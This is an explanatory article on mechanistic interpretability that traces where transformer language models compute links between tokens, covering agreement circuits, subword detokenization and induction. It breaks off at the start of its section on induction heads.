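# Where transformers compute the links between tokens

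## What a link between tokens is and where a transformer can hold it

A transformer is the type of neural network behind almost all current language models. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced it for machine translation. It receives a text as a row of tokens, each a word or a piece of a word, and turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers. The row doesn't mark which words belong together, but the output constantly depends on it. In "The senators behind the architect avoid spicy dishes", the verb has to agree with "senators", four words back, even though "architect" is right next to it. This sentence is slightly shortened from one in *Derivational Probing* (2025), a study of BERT, an early Google language model. For 984 of 1,000 sentences with this pattern, the smaller version of BERT gave the correct sentence a higher probability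 than a copy with the wrong verb form.

Here, a link is a relation between two token positions in a particular text. Linguists describe grammatical links as dependency relations, in which every word except the main verb depends on exactly one other word, its governor. "Senators" depends on "avoid" as its subject, "dishes" depends on "avoid" as its object, "behind" depends on "senators", and "architect" depends on "behind". These relations form a tree in which "senators" is one step from "avoid" and "architect" is three steps away, even though "architect" is closer to "avoid" in the text. A noun like "architect", which is close to the verb and can make it agree with the wrong noun, is called an attractor. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) explains the effect with the sentence "The keys to the cabinet are on the table".

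Correct verbs alone do not show where the link comes from. The input vectors might already contain it, or some component at some depth in the network might compute it afresh for each text.

### One sentence through the network

Suppose that all eight words stay whole, so that "The" stands at position 1 and "dishes" at position 8. The model looks up a vector for each token in a table, and the entry for "senators" is the same in every text. Since nothing else in their design recorded word order, Vaswani and colleagues added a second vector that encodes the position. The sum is the input embedding:

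$$x_i^{(0)} = e(t_i) + p_i$$

Here $t_i$ is the token at position $i$, $e(t_i)$ is its entry in the table, and $p_i$ is the position vector. Many later models drop $p_i$, so their input embeddings depend only on the token, and encode position later by rotating the vectors that attention compares.

From here on, each position has one running vector, to which every layer adds its output. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this vector the residual stream. After several layers, the vector at position 2 is the embedding of "senators" plus everything the layers have added there. Each addition stays unless a later layer cancels it.

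A standard layer has two parts, attention and an MLP. Attention consists of several heads that work side by side, eight of them in the original model. For position $i$ a head multiplies the running vector by a learned matrix $W_Q$ to get a query. It multiplies the vector at each position $j$ by another matrix, $W_K$, to get a key. The attention score is the dot product of the two, scaled by the square root of their length $d_k$:

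$$s_{ij} = \frac{(W_Q x_i)\cdot(W_K x_j)}{\sqrt{d_k}}$$

The softmax turns the scores for position $i$ into positive weights that sum to one:

$$A_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{m} e^{s_{im}}}$$

With these weights the head averages a third set of vectors, the values $W_V x_j$, and adds the result to the residual stream at position $i$ through an output matrix:

$$h_i = W_O \sum_j A_{ij}\, W_V x_j$$

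Elhage and colleagues point out that a head therefore has two halves. The product $W_Q^\top W_K$, the QK circuit, determines which positions the head reads from, and the product $W_O W_V$, the OV circuit, determines what it copies from them. This separation shows in the errors of small models. A single head that raises the probability of both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" must also raise that of "keep … in bay", because the QK circuit matches "in" to "keep" without access to what the OV circuit will copy.

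The MLP computes its output at each position from the vector at that position alone. It passes the vector through two matrices with a nonlinear step between them and adds the result at the same position. After the last layer, another matrix converts the vector at each position into scores for the possible output tokens.

Models that generate text from left to right also apply a causal mask, which sets $s_{ij}$ to minus infinity for every position $j$ after $i$ and so makes the weight zero. BERT has no such mask, so the positions of "senators" and "avoid" can receive information from each other. In a masked model, "senators" cannot receive anything from "avoid". A masked model also has to predict the verb before it appears in the input. It does this at "architect", in position 5, so the information that "senators" is plural must reach that position. Inspecting only the pair "senators" and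 "avoid" will therefore miss the place where the link affects the prediction.

### What an input embedding can and cannot contain

The vector $x_i^{(0)}$ depends only on the token at position $i$ and, in some models, on $i$ itself. Changing any other token in the text leaves this vector the same, so it cannot record a link that holds in one text but not in another.

In "The senators behind the architect avoid spicy dishes", the subject of "avoid" is "senators". In "The senators said that architects avoid spicy dishes", it is "architects". Both sentences have "senators" at position 2 and "avoid" at position 6, with the same input embeddings. The first-layer score between the two words depends only on those embeddings, so it is also the same. The attention weight can differ a little, and so carry a crude trace of context, because the softmax also includes the scores of the other words, some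 of which have changed.

All eight embeddings together determine the links trivially, because they determine the sentence. The argument is about single embeddings and pairs of embeddings.

An embedding can carry cues, most obviously part of speech and word form. Limisiewicz and Mareček (2020), in *Syntax Representation in Word Embeddings and Neural Networks*, survey older methods that give each word one fixed vector. In one of these, Word2Vec, adding the difference between the vectors for "drank" and "drinking" to the vector for "swimming" leads to "swam", and such analogies of grammatical form come out right in 68.9% of cases. Those vectors come from separate algorithms rather than a transformer's own embedding table, so the figure shows only what one vector per word can hold.

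Another cue is which tokens usually occur together. Elhage and colleagues find that the direct path from embedding to output, which skips every layer, helps to encode which token tends to come next, as "Obama" follows "Barack". A third cue is nearness, which can mislead. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (Yao, Boguraev and colleagues, 2026) tests pythia-1b, an open model with 16 layers, on phrases such as "The keys to the cabinet". The fully trained model chose the right verb in 94.8% of the pairs, and its errors occurred where the noun nearer the verb differed in number from the subject.

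"Senators" is always plural, but whether it is the subject of "avoid" depends on the sentence, so a transformer has to move information between positions to work that out. *The Architectural Bottleneck Principle* (Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues, 2022) notes that attention heads are the only components of a transformer with access to several tokens at once. Once a head has delivered the information that the subject is plural, an MLP can use it to make "avoid" more likely and "avoids" less likely, but the MLP cannot retrieve that information from another position itself.

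Some recent designs can bring in information about earlier tokens without attention. *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (Cheng, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes Engram, a DeepSeek module that uses the last few tokens to look up a stored vector and adds a weighted version of it to the residual stream at certain layers. At the position of "spicy", Engram can add information specific to "avoid spicy". It leaves the ordinary input embedding unchanged.

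*On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (Qwen Team, 2026) describes a model that replaces attention in three of every four layers with a recurrent component, which compresses the preceding text into a fixed-size state. These layers also use short convolutions that mix neighbouring positions. The model also has a lookup table for short token sequences and splits the residual stream into four branches. Attention is therefore not the only component that moves information between positions. The same form of argument still works, but it has to cover every channel through which one position can affect another, since a link specific to the text must have come through one of them.

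### Three places for a link

In a plain transformer that leaves three places to look, and they differ in how long their contents last.

The most permanent kind of link is the affinity between tokens that is fixed by the embeddings and weights. A head's QK circuit gives a fixed score for the embeddings of any two vocabulary items, before the model receives any input. For a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the full table of scores for one head has about 2.5 billion entries. An affinity between plural nouns and plural verbs would be useful for agreement, but it would link "avoid" equally to every plural noun in the sentence, not just its subject.

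The attention pattern is specific to the text. If the position that predicts the verb puts most of its attention on "senators", the link is in the attention weights $A_{ij}$. But the pattern belongs to one head in one layer, and later layers have no direct access to it. The head passes them only what its OV circuit copied.

The head writes what it copied into the residual stream as a vector, where the link can persist. The vector might be a direction that represents "the subject is plural", written at the position of "architect", or a binding ID, which is a mark shared by an entity and its attribute. Later heads and MLPs can read this vector, and it can change what those heads attend to.

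### A toy example

Suppose a masked model reads three tokens, "senators behind architects", and must predict a verb at position 3. Each token's vector has two coordinates. The first is 1 for a noun, and the second is 1 for a preposition. Position plays no part in the embeddings, so "senators" and "architects" are both (1, 0), while "behind" is (0, 1). These numbers are invented, and real vectors have hundreds or thousands of coordinates.

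Suppose a head turns any noun's vector into the query (2, −2), whatever the vector's second coordinate, and uses the vectors themselves as keys. Its scores are then higher for nouns and lower for anything with a preposition in its vector. From position 3, "senators" and "architects" both score (2·1 − 2·0)/√2, or 1.41, so embeddings alone give a tie. In a real model the two nouns would have different vectors and one would score higher, but it would be the same one whichever word stood between them.

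We can add a head in an earlier layer that reads only from the previous position and copies only the second coordinate. Position 1 has no previous position, so there the head reads position 1 itself. At position 3 it reads "behind" and writes (0, 1), so the vector there becomes (1, 1). The other two vectors do not change, because at both positions the head reads "senators", whose second coordinate is 0. The later head's query is still (2, −2), but the score for position 3 is now (2 − 2)/√2 = 0.

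| Position | Vector at input | Score | Weight | Vector after the earlier head | Score | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| senators | (1, 0) | 1.41 | 0.49 | (1, 0) | 1.41 | 0.77 |
| behind | (0, 1) | −1.41 | 0.03 | (0, 1) | −1.41 | 0.05 |
| architects | (1, 0) | 1.41 | 0.49 | (1, 1) | 0 | 0.19 |

If "and" replaces "behind" and its vector is (0, 0), the earlier head writes nothing at position 3, and the two nouns stay level at 0.45 each. Equal scores are correct for "senators and architects", since both nouns are subjects. The nouns have the same embeddings and positions as before, so the difference between their scores with "behind" comes entirely from the vector that the earlier head wrote.

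The algebra behind this is general. Write the vector at a position as $x^{(0)} + \Delta$, where $\Delta$ is everything that earlier layers have added, and write $W$ for $W_Q^\top W_K$. The score, before scaling, splits into four terms:

$$x_i^{(0)\top} W x_j^{(0)} + x_i^{(0)\top} W \Delta_j + \Delta_i^\top W x_j^{(0)} + \Delta_i^\top W \Delta_j$$

Only the leading term follows from the embeddings. In the toy example, the change comes from the term with $\Delta_j$ alone, where the earlier head has altered a key. Elhage and colleagues call this K-composition. In Q-composition the earlier head alters the query, and in V-composition it alters what the later head copies. They analyzed a trained model with two attention layers and no MLPs. The only substantial composition they found was K-composition, and it came from a single first-layer head that mostly attends to the previous token, much like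 the earlier head in the toy example.

### What probes, attention maps and interventions can show

In a model with billions of weights nobody can read off the answer as in the toy, so researchers rely on indirect evidence. The oldest kind is the probe, a small model that they train to predict some property from hidden states while the language model itself stays frozen. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, gives the linear form:

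$$\hat{y} = g(W_{\text{probe}}\, h_\ell + b_{\text{probe}})$$

where $h_\ell$ is the hidden state at layer $\ell$ and $\hat{y}$ the predicted property. A probe that succeeds on new sentences shows that the property is available at that layer to a simple readout. The network may still never read it; the survey mentions leftovers from earlier processing. Success can even come from the probe's own memory for words. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes the usual check, a control task that gives each word type a random label. A probe that learns the random labels just as well has told researchers little about the model.

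The standard measure for dependency trees is UUAS, the unlabelled undirected attachment score, which is the share of true edges that a probe recovers, ignoring their direction and grammatical label. The running example has eight words and so seven edges. A probe that links "avoid" to "architect" instead of "senators" but gets everything else right scores six out of seven, or 86%, even though it misses the one edge that matters for the verb. A probe with a high average UUAS can therefore still regularly miss a particular type of link.

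Pimentel and colleagues tested both whether syntactic information is available to BERT's attention heads and whether the heads use it. They argue that a probe without limits on its complexity proves little, since the hidden states contain as much information about the syntax as the sentence itself does. So they built a probe with exactly the form of an attention head and trained it on BERT's frozen hidden states. At layer 7 it extracted 28.0 of an estimated 31.2 bits of information about the syntax tree of an English sentence. When they put the weights of BERT's own heads through the same calculation, no head came close to a syntax tree. The probe shows that a head could use the syntax, and the paper allows that BERT's heads might still do so jointly.

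Attention maps, which display the weights $A_{ij}$, show which positions a head reads from and how heavily, but not what information it copies. Elhage and colleagues observe that heads often attend to a default token whose value vector is close to zero, so a large weight there moves almost no information. A position may also hold information about other words by the time a head reads it. Yao and colleagues found that in pythia-1b, the main head for agreement takes the subject's number partly from the preposition, and that this route carries about half as much of the effect as the direct route from the subject. An attention map would show "cabinet" reading from "to", which doesn't look like a grammatical relation.

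To show use, researchers have to interfere. In an ablation they remove a component's output, or replace it with its average over many texts, and see whether the behaviour suffers. In activation patching they run the model on two texts and insert an internal vector from one run into the other. Yao and colleagues do both with pairs like "The key to the cabinet" and "The keys to the cabinet". Let $G$ be the average log-ratio between the probabilities of the verb that is right for the original sentence and the verb that is right for its twin. Then

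$$\text{necessity} = \frac{G_{\text{original}} - G_{\text{ablated}}}{G_{\text{original}}}, \qquad \text{sufficiency} = \frac{G_{\text{original}} - G_{\text{patched}}}{G_{\text{original}} - G_{\text{twin}}}$$

The original gap was +3.48, and −3.48 for the twin sentence. Ablating head 7 in layer 13 cut the gap to +1.15, a necessity of 67%. Replacing the head's output with its output from the twin sentence moved the gap to −1.25, a sufficiency of 68%, so the model preferred the wrong verb. Almost all of this effect ran through one of the head's 256 dimensions. The study also identified ten upstream neurons at the subject's position that respond to plural nouns, and eight downstream neurons that raise or lower the verb forms.

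*Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024) also finds that the model detects grammatical number at the subject, in early layers. It works with learned features, which are directions in the hidden state that are each active on few inputs.

The plural neurons also respond when the text is only "The" and a plural noun, so they signal that the noun is plural but don't link it to a verb. The link begins with the attention head that carries the number to the position where the model predicts the verb. The experiment swaps only the subject's number, so it shows which head carries the number, but not how that head's attention scores come to favour "keys" over "cabinet".

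Other studies confirm that a model does not always use the information that can be read from its internal states. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) reports that a simple linear readout recovers relations between concepts and their parent categories in four models. In one of them, Qwen3 14B, changing the directions found this way often had little effect on the words the model predicted. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) breaks a probe for true and false statements into learned features. Removing the features that best matched the probe's direction changed the model's behaviour only about a third as often as removing features selected by taking into account how strongly they were active.

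Interventions also have weaknesses. If two heads perform the same function, removing one may change nothing. Removing a component can also cause damage too general to show what the component does. When Yao and colleagues ablated the first MLP at the subject's position, the model's prediction error rose sharply, while doing the same to a middle layer had almost no effect. They suggest that the first MLP may construct the number feature, but they left it out of their circuit because such broad damage doesn't show that it has one specific function.

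Papers number layers differently, so the same layer number can refer to different depths. Yao and colleagues count from 0, which makes their layer 13 the fourteenth of sixteen. Limisiewicz and Mareček count from 1 and warn that the papers they survey may not. *Derivational Probing* uses 0 for the embeddings, so its layer 5 is the output of the fifth layer, which Yao and colleagues would call layer 4. It reports that BERT aligns "authors" with "avoid" around layer 5 in a sentence where the agreement succeeds. However, its probe reads a weighted average of all layers up to that point, so any of them may contribute to the link.

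## Joining the pieces of a split word

Tokenizers keep common words whole and split rarer ones into pieces. GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, receives "Libertarian" as "Liber" and "tarian". A model turns the vectors for these pieces into one vector for the word in a process called detokenization. *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark, 2024) describes it as the first of four stages in a language model's processing.

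Researchers often study how models join the pieces by splitting words on purpose. Llama 2, an open model from Meta, has a single token for "poor", but it also accepts "po" followed by "or". The embedding of "or" is the same here as in "err" plus "or", so it isn't enough to tell whether the word is "poor" or "error". The causal mask prevents the position of "po" from receiving information from "or", so the model can form the whole word only at the last piece, using information from the pieces before it.

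How well a word's vector can be recovered from its separately processed pieces depends on the model. Peng, Chai and Søgaard (2025), in *Understanding Subword Compositionality of Large Language Models*, passed the halves of words, such as "li" and "mit", through six models separately. They added the two vectors and tested whether a linear map, fitted on other words, would take the sum to the vector for the whole word, "limit". In Gemma 2 and Aya Expanse this worked well even in late layers. In two Llama 3 models it worked moderately well for the embeddings and failed almost immediately above them. When both halves went through Llama in the same text, the sums matched the whole words well in the middle layers, so the pieces have to interact in Llama.

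### Affinities in GPT-2's first layer

A head in the first layer reads only input embeddings, so much of its behaviour follows from the weights. In *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models*, Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025) derived this behaviour from the weights of the smallest GPT-2, which has 12 layers with 12 heads each.

Two details of GPT-2 complicate the score formula. Before attention, a step called LayerNorm subtracts the mean of each vector's coordinates, divides by their standard deviation $\sigma$, and applies a learned scale and shift. Only the division is nonlinear, so Kamoda and colleagues fold the rest into the query and key weights. GPT-2 also adds a fixed bias vector to every query and every key. With $\hat{x}_i = x_i/\sigma_i$, the score before scaling is

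$$(W_Q \hat{x}_i + b_Q)\cdot(W_K \hat{x}_j + b_K)$$

Multiplying this out gives four products. The two that contain $b_K$ do not depend on $j$, so they add the same amount to the score of every position the head could read from. The softmax cancels such constants, which leaves

$$s_{ij} = \hat{x}_i^\top W \hat{x}_j + b^\top \hat{x}_j, \qquad W = W_Q^\top W_K, \quad b = W_K^\top b_Q$$

In the first layer $x_i$ is the token's embedding plus its position vector. Writing $e_i$ for $e(t_i)$ and substituting $(e_i + p_i)/\sigma_i$ for $\hat{x}_i$ gives six terms:

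$$s_{ij} = \frac{e_i^\top W e_j}{\sigma_i\sigma_j} + \frac{p_i^\top W p_j}{\sigma_i\sigma_j} + \frac{p_i^\top W e_j}{\sigma_i\sigma_j} + \frac{e_i^\top W p_j}{\sigma_i\sigma_j} + \frac{b^\top e_j}{\sigma_j} + \frac{b^\top p_j}{\sigma_j}$$

The first term compares the two tokens, and the second compares their positions. The next two mix a token with a position. The last two depend only on the position being read, one on the token there and the other on its place in the text. The separation is imperfect because $\sigma_j$ depends on token and position together.

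The token–token term is an affinity in the strict sense. Kamoda and colleagues fixed the current token and computed the term for each of the 50,257 vocabulary items. For "tarian", "Liber" scores highest in head 4, followed by "Liber" with a leading space. For "iens", "sap" and "Al" score highest in head 7, giving "sapiens" and "Aliens". The affinities also cross word boundaries. In head 7, "Albert" scores highest for "Einstein", and the top matches for "chloride" include aluminum, copper, vinyl and sodium.

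To compare the heads, they checked the scores against counts of neighbouring tokens in a large web corpus. Their measure, AUROC, is 1 if a head ranks every token that precedes the current one in the corpus above every token that doesn't, and about 0.5 if the ranking is random. Head 7 does best, averaging 0.88. Head 4, despite its success with "Liber", averages only 0.69, and four heads fall below 0.5. One of these, head 1, scores a token highest when it is identical to the current one, so it doesn't help join "sap" to "iens".

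Such affinities can form because a tokenizer splits words consistently. *How Do Language Models Acquire Character-Level Information?* (2026) explains that byte-pair encoding, the usual method, merges characters in a fixed order of priority. If merging b and c has priority over merging c and d, "abcd" ends up as "a" and "bcd", but with the opposite priority it can become "ab" and "cd". Because the order is fixed, the same pairs of pieces recur throughout the training text.

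The position terms favour nearby tokens. The last of the six terms rises almost steadily with $j$, so it is highest for the most recent tokens that the causal mask leaves visible. The term that compares $p_i$ with $p_j$ oscillates, but it is also high near the current position. After the softmax, the oscillations nearly vanish and the weight is concentrated on the last few tokens. In real web text, head 7's average attention from position 500 followed this prediction, but head 1's did not, because its token–token term varies far more than its position terms.

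Of the remaining terms, the two mixed ones contribute little. The term for the token being read matters more, and in head 7 it favours rare tokens.

"Tarian" thus attracts "Liber" before the model processes any text, and nearness helps pick out the right "Liber" if there are several. Kamoda and colleagues point out that this is only part of detokenization. A word that is already whole doesn't need to be joined to its neighbour, so something has to switch off attention to nearby tokens, and they did not find out what. The scores also don't show what a head copies. Some first-layer heads in the same model do something different. *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons* (2025) approximates the combined output of several of them as a summary of the surrounding text.

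### Comparing split words with whole ones

Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, studied what a model does with the pieces once it has them. They ran thousands of English words through Llama 2-7B twice, once as the usual single token and once split in two, and compared the vectors near the end of the network. Their measure, canonicity, is the cosine similarity between the vector at the last piece and the vector for the whole word:

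$$\text{canonicity} = \cos\big(h_{30}^{\text{split}},\; h_{30}^{\text{whole}}\big)$$

They count layers from zero, so layer 1 is the second of 32 and layer 30 is the second to last. They avoid the final layer because it reshapes the vectors to predict the next token.

Splits with higher canonicity also more often lead the model to the same prediction as the whole word. Among the fifth of splits with the highest canonicity, the model's top prediction for the next token matched the whole word's in 78% of cases, compared with 24% in the lowest fifth. For example, splitting "advanced" as "ad" and "vanced" leads to nearly the same predictions as the whole word, but splitting it as "advance" and "d" makes the model predict "raft" and "iet", as if the "d" had started "draft" or "diet". The split that makes sense to a linguist fails here, and the same happens with "shown", where "show" and "n" scores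 0.29 and "sh" and "own" scores 0.96.

The main experiments use pairs of split words that share a piece. In each pair, one word comes out well and the other badly.

- "Po" + "or" has a canonicity of 0.91 and "err" + "or" only 0.48. The last piece is the same, so the embedding at that position is the same too. Any difference there must have come through attention from the first piece. There are 6,409 such pairs.
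- "Fo" + "lder" scores 0.94 and "fo" + "od" 0.51. Here the first piece is the same, so attention has the same material to copy from it, and the difference must arise from how the model processes the second piece. There are 6,254 of these.

Busigin and Pinter then used activation patching, moving the output of one component at the last piece from the successful run into the failed one. If the component carries what makes "poor" out of "po" and "or", the run on "err" and "or" should now end up close to "poor". With $C$ for the similarity to the successful word's whole-token vector, the result is

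$$\text{gap closed} = \frac{C_{\text{patched}} - C_{\text{failed}}}{C_{\text{successful}} - C_{\text{failed}}}$$

### What attention and the MLP each contribute

When the first piece differs, patching the attention output of layer 1 closed 53% of the gap, more than any other single component. In one set of runs, it raised the similarity from 0.44 to 0.69, compared with 0.91 for successful splits. Patching anything in layer 0 had no effect. Patching the MLPs closed less of the gap in this setting, with a maximum of 28% in layer 2.

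When the first piece is shared, patching the same attention output closes 1% of the gap. The two runs have almost the same vector there, with an average cosine similarity of 0.95, so patching it changes little. Patching the output of the layer 1 MLP closes 53%. That output seems to contain something closer to the joined word, not only the identity of the second piece, which differs between the runs. The layer 0 MLP also receives the second piece, but patching its output did not produce a comparable reconstruction.

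Both patches also changed the model's predictions. With the attention patch, the top prediction matched the one for the intended whole word in 27.6% of cases, up from 3.5%. Inserting the attention output from an unrelated word produced a match in 3.9% of cases.

Attention in layer 1 also moves information between whole words, so the effect might have nothing to do with joining pieces. To check, Busigin and Pinter patched 1,000 ordinary two-word sequences such as "the cat" and "a cat". Because these sequences have no single-token version, they measured similarity to the final vector of the successful (source) run instead. By that measure, the patch closed 6.2% of the gap for ordinary pairs and 50.8% for split words.

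Three heads account for most of the attention effect. Patching head 27 alone closes 17% of the gap, and patching heads 24 and 28 together closes 7%. Patching all three at once closes 39%, more than the sum of the two separate effects. Almost all of this effect depends on the value vectors at the first piece. Patching the queries, keys or attention weights changes almost nothing.

This result differs from the work on GPT-2, where the interesting structure is in the scores, because the two studies examine different halves of a head. Busigin and Pinter's main input consists of a start marker and the pieces of one word, so a head can attend to very few positions, and only what it copies can make much difference. In a full sentence, it must also find the right piece among many tokens. *Information Flow Routes* (2024) identifies heads in the lower layers of a language model that do this. Unlike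 heads that always read from the previous token, they matter when the current token continues a word and hardly at all otherwise.

The output of the three heads points only slightly towards the embedding of the whole word, with an average cosine similarity of 0.053, compared with −0.01 for the other heads. Still, this similarity correlates moderately with success.

The MLP has to do the rest of the joining, over more than one layer. When Busigin and Pinter set the layer 1 MLP's output at the last piece to zero, canonicity fell from 0.95 to 0.78. Removing the layer 0 MLP had about as large an effect, and removing any MLP after layer 3 had almost none. By layer 2, a single direction in the hidden state separates the most successful splits from the least successful with an AUROC of 0.94, and in natural sentences a direction fitted there reaches 0.97.

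### Longer words and single characters

Busigin and Pinter also split words into as many as six pieces. For pairs such as "ant|ic|ipa|tion" and "part|ic|ipa|tion", which differ only in the first piece, they patched the whole hidden state at the last piece, one layer at a time. Patching closed 80% of the gap by layer 2 for two-piece words, layer 5 for three-piece words and layer 6 for six-piece words, so the third piece added about three layers and the next three pieces together added about one.

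Distance matters as well as length. If only the middle of three pieces differs, layer 3 is enough.

The middle positions of a split word pass information along. In "part|ic|ipa|tion", a head can copy information from "part" to "ic" in one layer, and a later head can copy the result from "ic" to a position further on. Elhage and colleagues call this V-composition. To test for it, Busigin and Pinter replaced the hidden state at a middle position of the successful run with the one from the failed run. The token at that position is the same in both words, so any damage must come from what the position had picked up from the first piece. Each position mattered for two or three layers, starting about one layer later than the position before it.

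Replacing all the middle positions at once lowered canonicity by up to 9% in three-piece words and 21% in five-piece words. In the longer words, this drop was larger than the sum of the drops from replacing each position separately, so the positions partly compensate for one another. With several routes available, joining an extra piece takes little extra depth.

The most extreme split makes every character a token. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness*, gave three models multiple-choice questions split this way and checked how many of the original tokens they could read from the hidden states. On one set of science questions, Gemma 2 9B recovered 96.8% of the original tokens at its best layer, and its accuracy fell by only 3.5 percentage points. Llama 3.2 3B recovered 69.9%, and its accuracy fell by 35.8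 points. Blocking attention between characters of the same word from the early layers on reduced accuracy substantially, while blocking it only in later layers reduced accuracy much less. Blocking it in just the first five layers also reduced recovery.

However, recovery by this measure doesn't fully explain how well a model handles split words. Qwen2.5 7B recovered just 53.8% of the tokens but lost only 2.3 points.

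### Position encoding and depth

Busigin and Pinter repeated the main tests on twelve models, the newest of them from 2024. In all of them, attention first brings in information from the earlier piece, and the MLP effect peaks at the same time or slightly later. The number of layers this takes varies widely with how the model encodes position. RoPE rotates the query and key vectors so that their match depends on the distance between the tokens. ALiBi lowers the attention score by a penalty that grows with distance. The oldest method, used in GPT-2, adds a learned vector for the token's absolute position to its embedding.

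| Position encoding | Models | Layer reaching 80%, two pieces | Three pieces | Four pieces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoPE | GPT-J, three Pythia models, Llama 2, Gemma 2 | 1–3 | 2–5 | 5–6 |
| ALiBi | BLOOM | 5 | 10 | 17 |
| Learned absolute | two OPT models, GPT-Neo, GPT-2 Large and XL | 5–10 | 8–14 | 11–17 |

Size, depth, tokenizer and training data do not divide the models in this way. For example, GPT-J and GPT-Neo share a tokenizer and a training corpus, but for words split into two pieces, GPT-J reaches 80% at layer 1 and GPT-Neo at layer 5. This is still a correlation across twelve models, and nobody trained the same model twice with only the position encoding changed.

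Busigin and Pinter suggest that with RoPE a head can pick out the previous position in one step, while a model with learned positions must first work out which position is the previous one. They have not tested this. The GPT-2 weights complicate the suggestion slightly, because the position vectors already steer first-layer attention towards nearby tokens. But favouring the last few tokens is less precise than selecting exactly one, so the suggestion may still be right.

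The table also shows that an affinity between pieces is, by itself, little evidence that the model has joined them. Kamoda and colleagues hoped that one layer of their 12-layer GPT-2 might capture the main mechanism. In the two larger GPT-2 models, patching the entire hidden state at the last piece after layer 1 closes only 2.3% of the gap. The smallest model was not among the twelve tested, so it may differ. But if it works like the larger ones, "tarian" can attract "Liber" in the first layer long before the model has put the word together.

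### Whether the MLP looks up a stored word

Kaplan, Oren and colleagues described the MLP's role more specifically in an earlier paper, *From Tokens to Words* (2024). They also worked mainly with Llama 2-7B, and they too found that attention comes first. The second piece of a word attends strongly to the first piece in the early layers and attends little to it after that. They argue that the MLPs then retrieve the word from an inner lexicon stored in their weights.

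Kaplan and colleagues compared hidden states with the input embeddings of whole words. When they split words artificially, the last piece's hidden state at layer 15 was closest to the embedding of the right word in over 80% of cases. In a similar test with misspelled words, the MLP outputs matched the intended word a few layers before the hidden state did. For words such as "eating", split into "eat" and "ing", they then deleted only the MLP outputs that matched the whole word, which came from about 5% of layers. The share of words they could recover fell from 85% to 18%, while deleting the same number of random MLP outputs changed almost nothing.

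That test is somewhat circular, because it removed the vectors that resembled the word and then checked whether the result still resembled it. A second test avoids this problem by splitting the names of countries and asking the model for their capitals. The model answered 88% correctly with nothing deleted, 74% after random deletions, and 41% after deletion of the outputs that matched the country's name, so it uses those outputs.

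Busigin and Pinter reject the idea that the layer 1 MLP performs a discrete lookup, in which it either finds the word or doesn't. They argue that such a lookup should produce a threshold, but when they multiplied the MLP's output by factors from 0 to 4, canonicity rose smoothly up to the normal strength and then declined.

This inference seems to me too quick on the paper's own terms, because the factor applies to the output, after the MLP has finished. A vector fetched whole from memory would also have a gradual effect if someone added it at half strength. Weakening the signal that the MLP receives from attention would be a better test.

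The two accounts are also more similar than they seem. Kaplan and colleagues describe their lexicon as "soft": several vectors contribute to one word, and more than one layer can supply it. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* suggests something similar.

That 2023 study of individual neurons found many in early MLP layers that respond to a particular compound word but not to either half in other combinations. Each of these neurons also responds to many unrelated things, so identifying a word requires a combination of them.

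### Words without a token of their own

Measuring canonicity requires a single-token version of the word as a reference, so Busigin and Pinter could test "poor" but not "Libertarian". They name this as a limitation of their study. It excludes rare words, technical terms and most names, which models routinely receive in pieces.

Models may join artificial splits differently from the splits a tokenizer normally produces. A tokenizer normally keeps "poor" whole, so a model rarely sees it as "po" and "or" in training. *Broken Tokens?* (2025) concludes that models can understand such unusual splits but are very unlikely to produce them. "Liber" and "tarian", by contrast, occur together whenever "libertarian" appears in training. A model could have stored that pair as a unit but still have to work out how to combine "po" and "or" when they appear. The experiments on artificial splits would then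 show this second method.

Other tests do cover naturally split words, but they identify the components involved less precisely. Kaplan and colleagues took the hidden state at the last piece of such a word, inserted it into a word-repetition prompt, and checked whether the model wrote out all the pieces. The model did so for 64% of the words with vectors from layers 5 to 7, while for 22.6% no layer worked. They also added some of these vectors to the model's vocabulary as new tokens, and the model could use them with almost no loss of overall accuracy. *Defragmenting Language Models* (2026) applies the same idea to many languages. Its method beats the alternatives for most languages in non-Latin scripts, but a simpler method called FVT does best for those in Latin script.

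*Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* (2024) reports a different sign of joining. In the early layers, probes lose the ability to recover the preceding pieces of a naturally split word from the vector at its last piece. The same happens with names such as "Eiffel Tower". The paper attributes this to a vector for the whole replacing the parts.

The hidden state at a name's last token often doesn't hold the whole name. Morand, Mothe and Piwowarski (2025), in *On the Representations of Entities in Auto-regressive Large Language Models*, trained a vector that prompts a model to write out a name from that hidden state. The best models reproduced up to 65% of names exactly. Some errors show that part of the name had survived, as when "Guenther Huber" became "Peter Huber" and "Rangoon" became "Yangon". One model reached 93% when it could also see the original text,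 so it can fetch the missing pieces through attention. A name's frequency in the training data mattered more than its number of tokens.

Morand and colleagues also looked for the layer that completes a name. They removed one attention or MLP block at a time, and only removals in the first layer noticeably changed the final vector. Several layers may be able to do the same work.

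## Continuing a repeated phrase

Given the text "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku continues with "Sally". If the aunt's name had been Polly, the right continuation would have been "Polly", so a fixed association between "Aunt" and one name can't explain this behaviour, which researchers call induction. *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task* (Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky, 2024) defines the task as finding each token's most recent earlier occurrence and outputting the token right after it, or a blank symbol if there was no earlier occurrence.

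The link runs from the second "Aunt" to "Sally", a different word. "Sally" is the right position because it follows the first "Aunt", but the embedding of "Sally" contains no information about the word before it.

### Two heads in two layers

In the two-layer model of Elhage and colleagues, the first-layer head that attends to the previous token writes this information, and an induction head in the second layer uses it.

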